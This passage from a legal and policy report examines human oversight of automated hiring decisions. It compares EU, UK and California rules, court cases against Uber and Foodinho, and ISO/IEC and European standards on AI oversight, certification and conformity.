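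Dutch courts have tested the idea most directly. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It told the Amsterdam District Court that software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost the account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

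In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding when it ruled in three linked cases against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. The court concluded that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a barristers' chambers writing from the drivers' side. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated. Across the three rulings, the court also treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions.

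Uber described its procedure in much the same way in both courts, but on appeal it lacked proof that the procedure worked as described. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* notes that Uber gave no example or figure showing that the team had talked to a driver before making a temporary block permanent. (The same summary reports the opposite outcome for the appeal, apparently repeating the first ruling.) BDK Advokati, a law firm, concludes from the case that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. The case is also a warning about the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, since two employees who each approve whatever the software flags add very little oversight.

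The appeal court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers in the deactivation case. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court held that Uber had not complied with the resulting order, and Uber had to pay €584,000 (*Uber fined 584000 in robofiring case for lack of transparency*).

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million for giving its riders no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the results of its scoring system. The system gave riders with high scores first choice of shifts, so a low score meant less work. Foodinho challenged the fine in court.

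The authority opened a second investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, again partly because riders could not get a human to review automated decisions. Both fines also covered other breaches, such as poor information and excessive data collection, so nobody can say how much of either fine was for the lack of human review.

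The guidelines and cases suggest that an investigator can ask for evidence of what reviewers saw, whether they could change the result, what training they had, how long they took, and how often they disagreed with the software. The GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard for an employer with no records.

### The incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer

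The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a perverse incentive to add a nominal human reviewer. An employer that openly automates its rejections needs a permitted ground, has to explain the logic involved and must offer human review to anyone who asks. It can avoid all three obligations by paying someone to click "confirm" and claiming that Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicant may then be worse off than with no reviewer, because she loses the right to ask for a real human review.

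EU law largely leaves it to courts and authorities to decide whether a human really made the decision. They can disregard a reviewer whose role is only symbolic, as in the Uber case, or treat the score itself as the decision, as in SCHUFA. Either approach works only after someone has brought a case and obtained the evidence, and a job applicant who receives a rejection email signed by a recruiter has little reason to suspect that she has a case.

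The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

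For now the detail comes from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its guidance on AI, first written under the old law, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This addresses automation bias more directly than the wording of Article 22.

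The UK also weakened the incentive to use a nominal reviewer by making it easier to automate decisions openly. An employer no longer needs one of the three grounds unless the decision involves sensitive data. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. An employer therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than it would in the EU. The drawback is that an employer may automate far more rejections, and applicants have to know about their rights and use them.

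California's privacy agency has adopted the most specific definition of the three. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. A business is exempt only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

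A reviewer who has authority but reads nothing fails this test. But the rules don't apply at all to a business that passes, so businesses still have an incentive to stage a review. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency removed that part in 2025. It would have included many CV-ranking tools, regardless of what the recruiters did.

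California's rules don't always lead to a human decision either. People can generally opt out of the technology, but a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human. Another exception covers hiring tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Under that exception, an applicant may be entitled to a notice and an explanation but not to a human decision.

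| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes review real? | Authority, competence and use of the relevant data, according to guidelines and cases | "Meaningful" involvement, with detail in ICO guidance | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other information, and authority to change the decision |
| May an employer fully automate a rejection? | Only on one of three grounds | Usually, with safeguards | Usually, with notice and sometimes an opt-out or appeal |
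| Can the applicant demand human review? | Yes, if the automated decision was lawful under the contract or consent ground | Yes | Not always |
| Can she sue over a breach? | Yes | Yes | No, enforcement is up to the agency and the state's attorney general |

### Testing the two recruiters

How the two recruiters fare depends on what they do with their 14 hours.

Suppose the recruiters look only at the top of the list, and the tool rejects everyone else at midnight. The rejection of the applicant in 412th place is then solely automated under all three regimes. The recruiters could have stopped it, but none of them considered her case.

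Now suppose they confirm all 600 rankings, at an average of 84 seconds each. If they see only a name and a rank, they fail the California test, and the EU and UK tests almost as clearly, because they aren't considering the relevant information. If they see the full CV and the job description, the outcome is less certain. None of the three regimes sets a minimum time, and 84 seconds may be enough to spot that an applicant lacks a required licence, but it is rarely enough to compare two similar careers. The employer would have a much stronger case if logs showed that the recruiters overrode the tool 30 times a day and wrote down their reasons, but would probably lose if the logs showed 600 confirmations in 20 minutes.

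The employer could instead have the recruiters read only the top 100 applications, which would give them more than eight minutes for each. Those 100 applicants would get a real review, but the rejections of the other 500 would clearly be automated. In the EU, the employer would then need a permitted ground for those rejections, most likely contract, with the uncertainty described above.

It would also have to offer human review to the other 500, which may take less time than it sounds. Suppose 5% of them ask for it and each review takes ten minutes (both figures are invented). Those 25 reviews would take a little over four hours a day, leaving almost six minutes for each of the top 100. This arrangement is easier to defend than 600 quick confirmations, and an applicant ranked 412th can have someone actually read her CV. Its weakness is that many people with good grounds to complain won't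 ask for a review.

### How the GDPR's fines compare

Breaches of Article 22 and of the right to an explanation fall into the GDPR's higher category of fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This applies even to small companies, whereas the AI Act caps their fines at the lower of its two figures.

| Company | Maximum under the GDPR | Maximum under the AI Act |
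|---|---|---|
| Employer, not a small mid-cap | €20 million | €15 million |
| Employer, small mid-cap | €20 million | €6 million |
| Vendor, independent | €20 million | €240,000 |
| Vendor, part of a €2 billion group | €80 million | €60 million |

The figures for the vendor apply only if it is a controller, as SCHUFA was. A vendor that just runs the tool on the employer's instructions doesn't have the duties in Article 22. A vendor that builds its own profiles of jobseekers and sells the scores to many employers might have them, and its maximum fine would then be more than 80 times its maximum under the AI Act.

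In practice, authorities have fined companies far less than this. GDPR fines must be proportionate, and none of those described here exceeds €5 million. Uber's payment is unusual because it came from a case that drivers brought with their union's support. Under Dutch law, penalties for ignoring a court order in such a case go to the claimants.

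## Reading voluntary oversight standards and checking certificates

The employer has to decide whether to buy the CV tool long before any authority inspects it, and the vendor may offer a certificate as evidence of good oversight. In December 2026, it would most likely be for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI. The certificate's value to the employer depends on what the standard requires, who checked compliance and whether they examined the CV tool.

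Vendors may also cite other documents on oversight, some of which contain nothing a vendor could breach.

| Document | Status | Requirements or guidance? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Requirements, plus guidance on carrying them out | How an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published April 2024 | Mainly guidance, with some requirements | Whether anyone can intervene in a system |
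| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft, ballot opened November 2025 | Guidance | Human oversight |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 | Voluntary recommendations | How an organisation manages AI risks |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, comments closed October 2026 | Both | Human oversight, with the AI Act in mind |

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to set up a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it runs its AI work. Senior managers must assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must assess the risks its AI poses to individuals, society and itself, and decide how to treat them. It must also audit itself and correct the causes of any failure to meet the requirements.

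The standard lists controls, which are measures that deal with risks, and the organisation compares the controls it has chosen with that list. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which sets out the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. It can leave out a control altogether or only for a specific AI system. The vendor could therefore keep event logs for its other products but not for the CV tool, if it documents a reason. An auditor can reject a poor reason, but the vendor has a good deal of freedom.

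The table of contents in the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) lists guidance on roles, reporting of concerns, monitoring, event logs, responsible use, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. All of these topics relate to oversight, but no heading is devoted to it.

The standard's definition of "effectiveness" is also weaker than the one researchers use. ISO/IEC defines it as the extent to which an organisation carries out what it planned and gets the results it planned. Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS look at whether oversight reduces harm or improves outcomes. If an employer plans for two recruiters to confirm 600 rankings a day, and they do, the plan is effective under the ISO/IEC definition. It would fail only if the employer had also set a target, such as the share of bad rankings the recruiters should catch, and missed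 it.

Some vendors may advertise conformity with "EN ISO/IEC 42001", the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The standards body CEN approved this edition in March 2026 without changing the text, so it adds no oversight duties. It also doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Controllability and the two guidance documents

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, covers the AI system itself. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight and set two conditions for it. The system must be able to show its current state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A CV-screening tool with a working stop button would still fall short if recruiters couldn't see which rejections were waiting to go out.

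TS 8200 also defines "safe state", a term that Article 14 of the AI Act does not define, as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Under that definition, a stopped CV tool with the 400 rejections still queued for midnight would be unsafe only if somebody had classed a wrongful rejection as an unwanted consequence.

ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. They count this as a failure to operate as specified, but say it doesn't mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, so an employer reading a vendor's claim about safe states should ask whose harm the vendor considered.

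TS 8200 also allows the controller to be a human "or another external agent", so one piece of software could control another. A vendor could therefore meet both conditions without involving a person.

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant to extend TS 8200 to human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. The 12-week international ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and the German public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. In June 2026 the British catalogue entry, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), still showed the November draft. Anyone who wants to rely on the document can check its current stage in ISO's catalogue. If the final version keeps the present scope, it will be guidance, so a vendor's claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC 42105" deserves some suspicion.

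The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, a blog post by the compliance company Speeki, highlights two items relevant to oversight. Govern 2.1 covers documenting roles, responsibilities and lines of communication, and Map 3.5 covers human oversight itself. Both are voluntary, although Speeki describes them as requirements. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST compliant" may only be giving its own opinion.

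### The draft European standard

The closest match to Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting ("pr" marks a draft). The German standards body DIN published an English edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, took comments until 7 October and sells the full draft from €105.20. The free contents list shows which topics the draft covers, but a reader needs the full text to tell a "shall" from a "should", and that wording could change after the comments. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* still listed the standard as a draft in mid-November.

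According to its scope, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains both requirements and guidance, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the hiring example, that organisation is the vendor. The framework would affect the employer mostly through the tool's design and manual.

The numbering of the EN 18229 parts has changed, which can mislead buyers. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE expected oversight to be in Part 1, along with logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). A Serbian catalogue entry from March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed Part 3 as covering transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. A brochure advertising oversight "in line with EN 18229-1" is probably out of date.

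The main part of the draft opens with risk management. The heading on identifying risk scenarios is followed by one on the "reaction timeframe", which is presumably how long a person has to step in. Suppose the CV tool finishes ranking at 5 p.m. and sends rejections at midnight. The timeframe is nominally seven hours, but recruiters who go home at five have no time to step in. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The vendor would struggle to use that for a CV tool, because it could delay the emails. The draft also has headings on overload and conflict, which would be the natural place to deal with 84 seconds per application, and on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight.

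**Three kinds of oversight measure.** The draft then has a heading for each of these:

- *Retrospective review:* for example, an analyst checks a month of rankings for differences between groups of applicants.
- *Alert-triggered intervention:* the tool flags a case and a recruiter looks at it.
- *Continuous monitoring:* someone watches the tool while it runs.

Alerts could help the two recruiters most. If the tool flagged 40 doubtful rankings a day (an invented figure), they would have 21 minutes for each one. But an alert only catches the kind of problem its designers expected, so none would go off if the tool marked candidates down for a career break and nobody had thought of that.

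None of the three headings mentions approving each decision in advance, which Baum and Laux call the gate. The closest is a heading in the part on remote biometric identification, about technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". Another covers mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. This could help investigators with the weak point of the two-person rule, since a log with two names doesn't prove that each person made their own judgement.

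The draft has headings on the conditions for passing oversight measures on to customers, such as employers, and on "limitations on residual risk". This may be the most useful part for employers if the final text firmly limits how much risk a vendor can leave to its customers, but a weak recommendation would change little.

The draft has one heading on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Testing would go further than Article 14, which only requires the vendor to enable awareness. But the page numbers show that the two sections together take up less than a page, so the draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test method.

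**Ways to intervene.** The draft treats four functions separately. Taking the words in their ordinary sense, they would look like this in the CV tool:

| Function | What a recruiter would do |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignore the ranking and judge the CV herself |
| Override | Move the applicant from 412th to 20th place |
| Reverse | Withdraw a rejection that the tool has already issued |
| Safe-state transition | Stop the tool and hold all queued rejections |

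An investigator could test each function separately. Many tools would probably do worst on reversal, because changing a database entry doesn't recall an email already sent, and the applicant may have taken another job by then.

The draft ends with documentation and an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act. The vendor can claim a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, so the annex alone doesn't provide one.

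### Who checks the certifier

ISO and IEC write standards but don't issue certificates. Certifiers issue them and are paid by the organisations they audit. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or COFRAC in France, checks the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules for certifying organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

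The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, illustrates how an accreditation body begins assessing a certifier. The form lists the requirements of both standards. The certifier names the internal document that addresses each requirement, and the assessors mark each entry "yes" or "no" and comment. This step checks paperwork, but accreditation bodies also send assessors to watch certifiers carry out audits.

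Many of the rules are about conflicts of interest. A certifier can't sell consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management to its 42001 clients, and it can't carry out their internal audits under another name. It can point out a weakness in the vendor's oversight but not recommend a specific fix. Under the general rules in NABCB's form, someone who has advised a client on its management system should normally stay out of that client's audits for two years.

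These rules don't remove the most obvious conflict of interest, which is that the vendor pays the certifier and can switch to another one. The certifier has to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, and it risks losing its accreditation if it is too lenient. How well this works depends on how often the accreditation body checks the certifier.

ISO/IEC also require each auditor to have at least four years of practical work in IT or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits. The audit team must know the client's sector and the laws on AI, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. The requirements don't list human factors, the study of how people work with machines, separately, although an auditor would need that expertise to judge oversight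 by two recruiters who have 84 seconds per application.

The field is also new. An audit team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027, experience of three information security audits is enough. An employer that receives a certificate in 2026 can reasonably ask which kind of experience the lead auditor had.

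### From the first audit to losing the certificate

Certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 follows a three-year cycle. In the first stage, auditors review the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff, look at records and observe work, usually only a sample of each, to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe.

Before the audit starts, the client has to tell the certifier about any information it won't show the auditors, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. ISO/IEC let the certifier decide whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the client gives suitable access.

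Auditors record a "nonconformity" when they find that the client has failed to meet a requirement. Suppose the vendor's own procedure requires a test of the override function before every release, and the auditors find two releases without one. If this was an isolated lapse, they would probably call it minor, and the vendor could get its certificate by presenting an acceptable plan to fix the problem. If the vendor had stopped testing altogether, they could call it major. The vendor would then have to correct the problem, and the certifier would have to verify the correction before granting the certificate. Someone who wasn't on the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

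After issuing the certificate, the certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year and does a fuller audit before renewing it. It can also audit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. If the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses a surveillance visit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the vendor still hasn't solved the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the affected activities.

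These sanctions are limited compared with those under the AI Act. A vendor that loses its certificate has to stop advertising it and may lose customers who insist on one, but it can keep selling the same CV tool. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority could order the vendor to withdraw the tool.

The applicant ranked 412th can complain to the certifier, which must have a process for handling complaints about its clients. Her complaint might lead the certifier to examine the vendor more closely. The certifier can't change the ranking or order anyone to pay her, and if only the vendor has a certificate, the certifier has no authority over how the employer's recruiters work.

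### Why a certified organisation can have a badly overseen system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation. ISO/IEC require the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A sticker reading "ISO 42001 certified CV tool" would therefore be misleading even if the vendor's certificate were genuine.

If the employer is also certified, the auditors will compare its recruiters' work with its own written procedure. If that procedure sets a minimum of three minutes per application, 84 seconds is a clear nonconformity. If it is vague about time, the auditors would have to make the harder argument that the employer underestimated the risk or provided too few resources.

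A certificate is some evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risks, that the organisation keeps records, and that an outsider has checked a sample of them. A vendor without these arrangements may not know which version of its ranking model a customer is using. But an auditor can confirm that they are in place without finding out whether recruiters notice a bad ranking.

Certifying the CV tool itself would need a different kind of scheme. ISO/IEC note that certifiers can build management system audits into schemes for AI products, processes or services under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The 42001 certificate would then be one input, alongside an assessment of the product. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (June 2024) is an early draft of guidance on designing such schemes. If a vendor claims its product is certified,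 the employer should ask which scheme it was certified under and what oversight tests that scheme includes.

### Checking the vendor's certificate

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool sends the employer a one-page certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. The details are invented, but the questions apply to any such certificate.

| What to check | What the certificate shows | What the employer should ask |
|---|---|---|
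| Scope | "Development of AI products for human resources" | Does this include retraining and customer support? |
| Sites | Head office only | Where does the team that maintains the CV tool work? |
| Systems covered | None named | Is the CV tool inside the management system, and since when? |
| Accreditation | The certifier's logo, but no accreditation mark | Has an accreditation body approved this certifier for ISO/IEC 42001? |
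| Exclusions | "Statement of applicability, version 3" | Which controls does version 3 leave out for the CV tool? |
| Dates | Issued March 2025, expires March 2028 | Is the certificate still valid, and when was the last surveillance visit? |

The scope is the first thing to read because the organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. This scope mentions development, so it might not cover what happens when a customer reports a strange ranking. If the maintenance team works at a second office the certificate doesn't list, the auditors may never have spoken to the people who retrain the model.

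Without an accreditation mark on the certificate, the employer can't assume anyone has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. The audit may still be sound, since anyone can legally sell certificates and some unaccredited certifiers may be competent. Accreditation bodies publish registers of the certifiers they have approved. The employer should check that the certifier's entry covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may be accredited for information security audits but not for AI.

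Exclusions are harder to find. The certificate has to give the version of the statement of applicability but needn't include the statement itself, so the employer has to ask the vendor for it. The vendor may refuse on grounds of confidentiality, but it could still let the employer read the entries on monitoring, event logs and responsible use. If it refuses that too, the employer would have to trust the vendor a great deal. The employer should also check that the version it receives is the one named on the certificate. If the auditors saw version 3 and the vendor sends version 5, the vendor may have dropped controls in between.

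ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, four months after this certificate was issued, so the first audit can't have followed the final version of those rules, though a later surveillance visit may have. The certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, so the employer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's PDF.

Even if the vendor answers all of this well, the employer still knows little about how well people can oversee the CV tool. The employer should ask to see a recruiter override a ranking, reverse a rejection and stop the queue. It should also ask for the results of any trials in which users had to spot wrong rankings, and how long they had to review each application. If they had five minutes, the results don't carry over to recruiters who have 84 seconds.

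## Establishing whether a voluntary standard has legal effect

A voluntary standard has legal effect only if a statute, a contract or a court attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it. Those consequences can favour either side in a dispute. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, may win a vendor customers, but it gives the vendor no protection under the AI Act.

| Route | Whom it mainly helps | Position for oversight of the CV tool in December 2026 |
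|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | The provider | Not available, because the oversight standard is still a draft |
| Safe harbour | The company under investigation | Available in Texas, within limits |
| A law that makes a standard compulsory | The enforcer | The AI Act doesn't do this |
| Contract | The customer | Available if the employer negotiates it |
| Law against false claims | Authorities, customers and competitors | Available if the vendor overstates its compliance |
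| Negligence and similar claims | Either side | Up to the court |

### What a presumption of conformity changes

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act gives systems that follow it a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that these systems meet the Act's requirements, but only as far as the standard covers them.

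Without a cited standard, the vendor has to persuade an authority that recruiters can "effectively" oversee its tool. If the vendor can show that it followed one, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards. Suppose the standard required a stop button that freezes all outgoing emails within ten seconds (an invented figure), and the vendor's tests showed that its button takes eight. An authority would struggle to argue that the button is too slow.

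A precise standard also helps the authority. If the button took 30 seconds, an investigator could measure that with a stopwatch, and the vendor would lose the presumption on that point. The vendor could still argue that 30 seconds satisfies Article 14, because the standard is voluntary, but it would have to explain why the experts' figure was stricter than necessary.

A cited oversight standard offers the employer little benefit. Article 40(1) concerns the requirements for the system itself, so the standard wouldn't create a presumption that the employer had assigned suitable people under Article 26.

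Even when the presumption applies, an authority can use Article 82 to demand that the vendor change a system that complies with the Act but puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the standard itself is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### From the Commission's request to a citation

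The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, then drafts them. Commission officials attend its meetings and point out problems but don't write the text. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally hold a second, formal vote on the final version. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

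The Commission has also begun to look at some drafts earlier. The committee sent it the draft on risk management before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). That should reduce the risk of publishing a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite.

The annex to the cited standard matches the standard's clauses to the Act, so reading it is the quickest way to find out what the presumption covers. If the annex listed clauses on stopping and overriding the system but none on interpreting its output, the vendor would have to prove separately that recruiters can interpret the rankings.

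European bodies can adopt international standards for this purpose, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not suitable. According to the European Commission, its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

### Two missed deadlines and one citation

The European Commission made its request in May 2023, 14 months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal. According to its amended request, the original addressed the areas covered by the proposal for the Act. The committee therefore began work on requirements that lawmakers could still change.

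According to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the committee missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then the extended deadline of August 2025, which the Commission had set in June.

CEN and CENELEC responded with a shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) as "exceptional and temporary". If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can publish it without the formal vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version.

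EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be both adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came 41 months after the original request.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have documented procedures, including for design, testing, risk management and monitoring after sale. It doesn't give a presumption of conformity with Article 14. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC lists human oversight among the subjects the standard addresses. A vendor that follows the standard may well plan its oversight better, but it can have an excellent procedure for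 testing override buttons and still sell a tool that recruiters can't interpret.

Sellers don't always make this clear. BSI, which publishes the British edition, advertises the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which a hurried buyer could take to mean the whole Act. It is sensible to ask which article any such claim refers to.

Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Article 14, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. A provider can probably rely on the citation of EN 18286 for Article 17, but an opponent could use Article 40(1) to dispute this.

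### How far the oversight standard has got

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, and DIN stopped taking comments on it in October 2026. If the enquiry goes well, a shortcut could allow the standard to be published without another vote. A trade union that asked in October for a minimum review time might then have to wait for the second edition to get one, even if the committee agreed with the request.

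EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the oversight standard by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite it before Article 14 applies to the CV tool on 2 December. Even then, the vendor would have almost no time to redesign anything. The Commission may also take longer to cite this standard, because how much oversight is enough is more contentious than how to run a quality management system.

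If the standard is late, Article 14 still applies on schedule, but vendors have no presumption of conformity. Vendors of biometric systems would also lose the option of assessing their own systems, unless the Commission had issued a substitute for the standard.

### Common specifications as the fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or delivered something that doesn't comply with the request. Second, the Commission must have cited no standard covering the requirement and expect to cite none within a reasonable period.

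The missed deadlines of 2025 appear to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet while a draft is moving towards publication. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex, the Commission should also consider whether the standard's technical complexity explains the delay before it turns to common specifications. The Commission therefore seems more likely to wait for CEN and CENELEC, at least until well into 2027.

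Common specifications would put more pressure on a provider than a harmonised standard does. The provider can ignore the standard without giving a reason, but if it departs from common specifications, it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. An investigator could start by asking for that justification.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour shields a company from some or all liability if it followed a named standard or framework. The AI Act has no safe harbour in this sense, because an authority can rebut a presumption of conformity. Some US states offer companies stronger protection.

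The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with either NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify, although the law doesn't name it.

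Following the NIST framework is only half of the test, because the company's own review must also find the violation. Suppose the vendor sells its tool in Texas and one of its engineers has deliberately built in a rule that marks down applicants of a particular religion. If the vendor follows the framework and its own review finds the rule, it has a defence. If a journalist finds the rule first, following the framework may not be enough, although the law has separate defences for companies that learn of a violation from other people's feedback or from testing.

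This defence moves the argument from what the tool did to how the company managed it. The Texas attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would have to examine whether the vendor actually managed its risks. The dispute would also be about discrimination, since the law doesn't impose a general duty of human oversight on private employers. A state safe harbour can't block a claim under federal discrimination law.

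This protection can be short-lived. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. It offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then rewrote it to focus more on notices, explanations and human review than on risk management programmes. A company that bought a certificate in 2025 to qualify for the defence may no longer have it, and would have to check the text that will apply to its conduct.

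### Laws that make a standard compulsory

A legislature or agency can also write a standard into a binding rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If a regulation required every recruitment tool to comply with a specific edition of a standard, each "shall" in that edition would become a legal duty. The vendor would lose the choice of method it has under Article 40, and an investigator could check compliance clause by clause.

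US federal agencies regularly incorporate voluntary standards into regulations by reference. OMB's Circular A-119 generally directs them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation, and the text must be reasonably available to the people it affects. Approval covers one edition, so if the standards body later strengthens its oversight clause, the new version is not binding until the agency amends the regulation.

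The effect of incorporating a standard into law depends on what the standard contains. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is mostly guidance, so a law that incorporated it without changing the wording would create few duties. Anyone who finds a standard cited in a statute needs to check which edition applies and whether companies must comply with it or merely "take it into account".

### Putting a standard into a contract

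The employer can make the standard binding on the vendor without new legislation by writing it into the purchase contract. A good clause would name the edition of the standard and the CV tool, require a test report for every release, and let the employer withhold payment or end the contract if a release fails. "The vendor complies with applicable AI standards" would be a weaker clause, because there may be no standard that strictly applies.

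The employer can also ask for things that no standard yet requires, such as a button that reverses a rejection before the email goes out. A court would then only have to decide whether the button works. A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small employer, so this route works best for buyers with some bargaining power.

Complying with a cited standard doesn't settle a contract dispute either. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a builder used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, but the Court of Justice held in 2016 that the presumption of fitness under EU construction law didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the goods were of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, the vendor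 could be presumed to comply with the AI Act and still lose to the employer over a tool that didn't perform as the contract required.

Public bodies have less freedom in drafting. Under EU procurement law, a city that refers to a standard in a tender must generally accept equivalent solutions, so it can't reject a bidder merely for lacking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The bidder must prove equivalence, and a losing competitor can challenge the decision.

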